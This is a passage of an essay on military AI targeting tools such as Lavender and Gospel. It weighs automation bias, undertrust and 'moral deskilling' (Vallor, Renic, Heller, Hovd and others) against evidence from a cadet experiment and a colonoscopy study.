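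Heller accepts that automation bias is real and powerful, but points out that it does harm only when the machine is wrong. When the machine is right, the danger is undertrust, in which people reject good advice without good reason. He concludes that people should be in the loop if we cannot trust the weapon and out of it if we can. Both he and Renic doubt that a human supervisor is much of a remedy, Renic because he expects the supervisor to defer to the machine too easily, and Heller because he fears the supervisor will interfere when the machine is right.

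Heller's point shows that Renic's account of control assumes the power to override is a protection. An officer can also use that power to insist on bombing a building that the software has marked as civilian.

However, Heller's rule works only if the army knows how far to trust the system. If the system is right nine times out of ten, a reviewer is useful only if he can spot its mistakes, which takes time and information. If the army removes him because the system has performed well, it also loses someone who might notice when an update or a new battlefield makes the system perform worse.

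### The Canberra experiment

Renic and Heller thus expect people to make opposite mistakes with a machine's advice. In 2024 researchers at UNSW Canberra ran an experiment on a small part of this question. Renic is associate director of their lab but did not co-write the paper.

The participants, all officer cadets, played the gunner of a remote weapon protecting a reconnaissance team. Each watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which a stranger appeared and produced an object, and either clicked a mouse to shoot or held fire. The object was a rifle or a camera in one set of clips, and a gun or a phone in the other. Some clips had correct or incorrect text labels imitating an AI system, and others had no labels. In the first round, with 54 cadets, the labels did not significantly affect whether the cadets made the right decision. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suspected that the pictures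 were too clear for anyone to need help, so they darkened and blurred the clips for a second round with 27 new cadets. Correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still made no significant difference.

This result counts against the simple prediction that people will follow whatever the AI tells them. Many cadets reported that they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake, which is closer to Heller's undertrust. They also stayed confident when they were wrong, and the labels did not help them. In the rifle-and-camera clips, the camera had an unusual shape, and the paper's estimates imply that most cadets would shoot a man in military clothing who was holding it. The paper describes its results as showing signs of hesitation to fire, but these estimates suggest the opposite.

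The experiment could easily have missed a real effect. In the blurred rifle-and-camera clips, the estimated chance of a correct decision was 87 per cent with an incorrect label and 70 per cent with no label. The sample was so small that even this 17-point gap, in an unexpected direction, was not statistically significant. An earlier pilot study by the same team suggested that labels have some influence.

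The set-up also left out most of the conditions that worry Renic. The cadets could see the person for themselves, while an officer reviewing a Lavender entry depends largely on what the software and other analysts have gathered. Some cadets found the clips too slow, and no commander was pressing them for more targets. The labels were wrong as often as they were right, so the cadets had good reason to ignore them. A system that is right nine times out of ten would probably earn more trust, and its occasional errors would be harder to catch. The researchers recommend further tests with more reliable labels, less time and higher stakes. Each session lasted about 20 minutes, so the experiment could not measure whether months of using such labels would change how well the cadets judge without them.

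## Vallor's moral deskilling and how Renic's argument compares

More than a decade before the Canberra experiment, Shannon Vallor asked how years of working with such systems would affect soldiers' judgment. In *The Future of Military Virtue*, Vallor (2013) warned that automation could cause a "moral deskilling" of the military profession. She meant drones, robots and cyber weapons, but also software that ranks human targets. One of her examples was a West Point algorithm that identified the most valuable people to attack in a terrorist network and tended to rank mid-level lieutenants above top commanders. She thought an army that attacked the targets it picked would be automating war, even if it sent commandos to do the killing.

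### Vallor's argument

Vallor starts from Aristotle's view that virtues come from practice. A child learns honesty by copying someone honest, and after enough repetition she sees for herself why it is good. She also learns when to tell the truth, to whom, and how much of it. Aristotle called the ability that guides such choices phronesis, or practical wisdom.

For Vallor, moral skill is knowing how to act well. Virtue requires this skill, since a person who means well but lacks it will keep getting things wrong. But a skilled person may still not be virtuous, because he may fail to use the skill or use it only to look good. Vallor argues that soldiers need moral skill to judge when to use force, against whom and how much, and that they acquire it by making such judgments and learning from their mistakes. If machines make the judgments, soldiers lose the practice, then the skill, and eventually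 the virtues that depend on it, such as courage, honour and compassion.

The term "deskilling" goes back to Harry Braverman's 1974 book on industrial work, which described how machines and management methods made craftsmen's knowledge redundant. Vallor admits that computers seem to have raised workers' skills about as much as they have lowered them. She therefore treats whether a particular technology deskills anyone as an empirical question. She has no measurements from armies and claims only that the risk is serious.

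Vallor argues that practised virtue is useful to soldiers under fire because they must decide in seconds, and it lets them see the right course quickly without working through principles. This answers the objection that such soldiers have little moral reflection to lose. Not every commander has this ability, but she thinks catastrophe becomes much more likely if nobody in the chain of command does.

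This is why Vallor doubts human supervisors. Suppose a program defends a government network and needs an officer's permission each time it strikes back at an intruder. To overrule it well, the officer has to know what a proportionate counterattack looks like. Officers can learn that only by making many such decisions and hearing from people who are already good at them, but the program now makes those decisions. The first officers would have experience from before the program, but their successors would only have approved or rejected its requests. Supervising would not teach them much. Vallor expects that someone who oversees dozens or hundreds of drones, with a fraction of a second for each veto, may have less discretion than an air traffic controller.

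This problem would remain even if every officer had plenty of time and no automation bias, so it adds to Renic's reasons for doubting human approval.

### Why the loss would matter even if fewer civilians died

Vallor assumes, for the sake of argument, that machines will make fewer errors than the best-trained soldiers, as the roboticist Ron Arkin expects. She says their use would still have a downside.

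Part of her reason is that moral skills are valuable in themselves. She compares them to handicraft: people would regret it if nobody could make beautiful things any more, even if factories made equally good ones. The comparison is too weak for her argument, because few people would insist on handmade goods if people died making them, and Arkin's machines are supposed to save lives.

She is more persuasive about what military virtue does. The expectation that soldiers will fight honourably separates them from criminals and mercenaries. It gives them a reason to spare civilians and sometimes each other, helps them live with what they have done, and lets their society take them back. American veterans of the Second World War came home to parades, while Vietnam veterans often met hostility. Vallor thinks the public turned on the Vietnam veterans because it could no longer see their service as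 virtuous. Where armies abandon the ideal of honourable service, as in Rwanda and Srebrenica, distrust and fear last for generations.

These are consequences, so they can be weighed against the lives that machines might save. Vallor accepts that lower civilian casualties must count in any moral assessment, but she does not say how many lives would outweigh the loss of military virtue. Heller asks Renic and Schwarz whether they would forbid a weapon that spared civilians, and the question is just as awkward for Vallor. Moreover, her worst cases were massacres by human soldiers, and it isn't obvious that machines that killed fewer people would leave as much hatred behind.

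### Her remedies

Vallor considers reversing automation completely, which she calls perhaps ideal but unlikely, since armies find automation so useful. She also considers giving the moral training to the engineers who write the software, but they too would need practice, which reading books on just war does not provide. Simulators might help, though she doubts that they can reproduce the detail and gravity of real decisions.

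Vallor prefers to automate only where human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate, and to leave soldiers enough other decisions to practise their judgment on. This approach works well for missile defence but is harder to apply to infantry combat, because anyone persuaded by Heller's evidence on tired and frightened soldiers could conclude that human judgment is gravely inadequate almost everywhere.

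Vallor would also build AI that supports moral skill. It could draw a soldier's attention to morally important features of the battlefield, or show him how his pattern of decisions compares with the standards of restraint his army professes. Such a system might alert an officer to a school next to the target and leave her to decide what to do. Gospel and Lavender do nearly the opposite, since they give the officer a conclusion to check.

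Vallor kept the argument in a 2015 article, *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a Machine Age*, but made part of it stricter. In 2013 she had only expressed doubts about simulators. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, quotes a passage from the later article in which she says that soldiers cannot acquire the virtues in a classroom "or even in a simulator", but only in the actual context of war.

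Ringquist and Thompson (2026), two soldiers who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, are more hopeful about training. In *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases*, they apply moral deskilling to decision-support software. They point out that deferring to a machine is also a practice, so an officer who does it every day is forming a habit, even if the machine makes her decisions more accurate. They connect this with akrasia, Aristotle's term for weakness of will, because the quick answer tempts her to skip the deliberation that would develop her judgment. They think it would be imprudent for officers to ignore useful tools, but that military schools should train people against overreliance. They decline to judge whether Israeli commanders in Gaza lost any moral skill.

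### How Renic's argument differs

Renic does not cite Vallor in *Crimes of Dispassion*, *Inhuman-in-the-loop* or his 2026 article. The closest link between them is his co-author Schwarz, who describes a "de-skilled" moral agent in *Silicon Valley Goes to War*, an article she wrote alone. She does not cite Vallor either, and draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who thought that modern people feel ashamed of being less perfect than their machines and are therefore tempted to let the machines decide. Schwarz borrows the phrase "ethical muscle memory" for the ease that comes from having faced similar problems before, and thinks this ease wastes away when technology takes over morally important decisions. This is very close to Vallor's argument, but when Schwarz wrote with Renic two years later, they based their account of the killers mainly on Kelman.

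Aristotle asked how people become good, and Vallor accordingly worries about officers who never learn to judge. Kelman asked how people with ordinary morals come to take part in massacres. Renic and Schwarz likewise worry about officers who know how to judge, but work in a system that gives them few occasions to do it and the impression that somebody else already has. In their account, these officers lose agency, meaning the ability to act on their own values, while they work there.

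Neither side says how quickly these effects would occur. But a skill that took years to build should not disappear in a week, and a whole profession would lose it only as new officers replaced old ones. Kelman's processes, by contrast, could affect a competent officer almost at once.

If an infantry major with 20 years' experience joined a targeting cell that approves 80 strikes an hour, Vallor's reasoning suggests she would be about as good a supervisor as the army could find, and the problem would start when she retired. By Renic's reasoning, her experience might not help much, because she would have 45 seconds for each case and superiors who wanted more targets. If a new lieutenant joined a cell that considers three targets a day, Renic would have little complaint about the pace, but Vallor would ask where the lieutenant had learned to judge the targets.

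Their remedies also differ. Vallor wants to give soldiers their practice back, while Renic mostly wants to change their working conditions by giving them more time and real power to override the software. For decision-support systems, training that restored the skill would meet part of his concern, since it might also strengthen the inclination to reason ethically. But he would still have almost as much to object to if an army trained its reviewers well and then doubled their workload. For autonomous weapons, training would not satisfy him, because he and Schwarz object to what happens to the target, however skilled the operator is.

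### Skill and wisdom in Renic's later work

In the abstract of *Tragic reflection, political wisdom, and the future of algorithmic war*, Renic calls others' concern about "de-skilling" "valid, but too narrow in scope", because AI also endangers wisdom. In a conference abstract for the same paper, he wrote that military and political institutions that adopt AI uncritically present a "potentially deeper challenge", because they come to value knowledge drawn from data at the expense of political wisdom.

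This is a fair criticism of people who fear only that officials will forget how to analyse intelligence, but it fits Vallor less well because her concept of moral skill already includes much of what Renic calls wisdom. In her view, people develop moral skill and practical wisdom through the same repeated practice, so an army that lost that practice would lose both.

Renic means something different by wisdom, though. His 2026 article calls for a "tragic sensibility", an acceptance that foresight is limited, that uncertainty is permanent and that unconstrained ambition is dangerous. He fears that AI will give leaders wrong answers about war and also steer them away from the right questions. His example is NATO's intervention in Libya in 2011. A capable forecasting system would have correctly predicted a swift military victory, but the country then fell apart politically, and slave markets later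 appeared on its coast. The intervening governments needed to ask what they would count as success. Ukraine faces the same question, since success could mean retaking Crimea, recovering the land that Russia has seized since 2022, or surviving as an independent state. An estimated chance of success is of little use until someone has chosen among these goals, and the choice cannot be derived from data.

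Vallor's wise officer sees what a situation requires and does it, whereas Renic's wise leader may have to conclude that no good option exists and that even a just war is not worth fighting. The wisdom Renic describes seems hard to acquire by repetition, since most leaders start few wars and no two are alike. This may be why Renic recommends room for deliberation and honesty about what war is like, while Vallor recommends practice.

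But NATO's governments misjudged Libya without AI, so the case shows that leaders can lack wisdom, not that software takes it from them. Renic bases his account of the software's effect partly on a study of interfaces, according to which they can "habituate users into patterns of action". He comes closest to Vallor here, because he too describes habits that people form through repeated use. Schwarz cites the same study and notes that most such work concerns commercial products, with too little on military ones.

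### Güneysu's combined account

Güneysu's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026) combines the two arguments. Kelman explains how the process begins, when operators defer to the system as they would to a superior officer. Vallor explains what happens later, when experienced people lose skills they no longer use and recruits train to a lower standard. If Güneysu is right, Renic and Vallor are describing an earlier and a later stage of one process, and an army might have to deal with both.

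Renic's evidence is weaker than his theory. He cites soldiers in Gaza who mocked the dead, a soldier who recorded a demolition as a birthday present for his two-year-old daughter, and officers who quickly approved Lavender's lists. He sees these as early signs of moral deskilling, but accepts that further research must establish how much AI contributed. The soldiers' behavior is not obviously an effect of targeting software. The officers' quick approvals are more relevant, but they fit Kelman's account better than Vallor's because they came in the first weeks of the war, probably too soon for officers to have lost a skill through disuse.

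### Critics of the deskilling thesis

Hovd, a researcher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, accepts that armies can lose moral skill but thinks Vallor is wrong about where the loss occurs. He says her argument works only if military virtue is a separate kind of virtue that people can acquire only in war. He objects that most soldiers see far too little combat to acquire virtue that way. He adds that this premise would undermine civilian control of the military, because members of Congress would be as unqualified to oversee generals as the supervisor in Vallor's argument is to oversee machines.

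Hovd thinks soldiers bring much of their moral skill with them from ordinary life. He points to one of Vallor's examples, Hugh Thompson, the American pilot who landed his helicopter between advancing troops and fleeing villagers during the My Lai massacre of 1968. Thompson grew up in Georgia in a family that denounced racism, and he had been a boy scout and active in the Episcopal church. Hovd sees no reason to think Thompson learned to act as he did only, or even mainly, in war.

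This objection weakens the 2015 version of Vallor's argument more than the original. In 2013 she required only that a supervisor had practised decisions "of the very same or a similar kind", which leaves some room for experience from elsewhere. She could also reply that Thompson faced an unmistakable crime. People can learn from a decent upbringing not to murder villagers, but not how much civilian harm is excessive for a given military gain. An officer who reviews AI recommendations has to answer that second sort of question far more often.

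Hovd argues that what counts as skill depends on the institution around the person. When a basketball league changes its rules, a good player can become a worse one without changing physically or mentally. Drones similarly made air strikes cheaper and politically easier for the United States, allowing it to conduct them on a larger scale. The Obama administration argued that drones do not in themselves violate the laws of war, and that America had used air strikes against enemy leaders since the Second World War. Hovd objects that this reasoning ignores scale, and so misses what it is like for a population to live under armed drones. He therefore expects deskilling mainly among military leaders, who are responsible for the campaign as a whole.

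This agrees with Renic's 2024 remark about institutions and with the concession in *Crimes of Dispassion* that dehumanization in the drone programme occurred mainly at the level of policy. Unlike Vallor, Hovd sees little ethical problem if moral knowledge moves from soldiers to procedures and machine design, provided the institution still acts well.

Guha and Galliott raise a more basic objection in *Autonomous Systems and Moral De-Skilling*, published in the Journal of Military Ethics in 2023. They argue that deskilling may be the wrong concept, that writers confuse "the warrior" with "the soldier", and that the usual picture of autonomous weapons is highly speculative. The first complaint has some merit, since Braverman was describing how managers took control of production from workers, and armies do not adopt targeting software for that reason. But Vallor's argument depends only on the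 simpler claim that people lose skills they stop practising.

Güneysu answers the charge of speculation by citing studies of deskilling in civilian work, such as nursing, and he expects armies to follow the same pattern. That is a reasonable guess. The charge is also somewhat weaker now that armies use targeting software much like what Vallor imagined in 2013, though its use does not show that officers have lost moral skill. The ethicist Nigel Biggar thinks AI will leave soldiers "differently skilled". Güneysu replies that the new skills may be lesser ones, which is possible, but he has no measurements to show it.

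Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, argue that the martial virtues have survived every earlier change in weapons. A church council condemned the "murderous art" of crossbowmen in 1139, yet soldiers with crossbows, rifles and aircraft went on showing courage and mercy. Their main modern example is from Ukraine, where drone pilots in 2023 hunted a Russian draftee, Ruslan Anitin, through his trenches until he came out with his hands up and pleaded for his life. The pilots suspected a trap but hesitated, and officers conferred and ordered them to take him prisoner. The pilot who first made contact said afterwards that he had felt sorry for Anitin, even though Anitin was an enemy.

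The case is good evidence that people can feel mercy through a screen. It is much weaker evidence against Vallor's or Renic's argument, because people flew these drones and decided whom to attack, as they had with crossbows. Anitin survived because someone was watching him in particular, had time to hesitate, and could ask officers with the authority to spare him. A reviewer who has 20 seconds to check a name on a list has almost none of these opportunities.

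### Evidence of skill loss over time

The best-known measurement of skill loss after AI use comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. In examinations carried out without the tool, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4 per cent of the time in the three months before its introduction and 22.4 per cent of the time in the three months after. The study was observational, so other changes at the centres, such as a heavier workload, may explain some of the fall.

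If the effect is real, even experts can lose a skill within months, so the deskilling Vallor describes could appear well before there is a new generation of officers. Some of this loss would carry over directly to moral judgment, because practical wisdom includes noticing what matters. For example, an officer who no longer spots the child at the edge of the drone footage cannot take her into account.

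The study does not show that people who rely on AI come to care less, or weigh harm to others less well. Such changes are also harder to measure. A laboratory can confirm that a growth was an adenoma, but there is no equivalent test for whether a strike was excessive, and experienced commanders may disagree about it.

An army could still run a rough test. Before joining a targeting cell, officers would judge a set of recorded cases without software, including some lawful strikes that most experienced commanders thought unnecessary. A year later they would judge a similar set, again without software and with no time limit, alongside a comparison group who had done other work. If the targeting officers' judgment had worsened, Vallor's fear would have some support, and giving them more time to decide at work would not be enough to restore it. If they judged as well as before, Renic could still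 be right, because his main concern is how they decide while they are in the cell.
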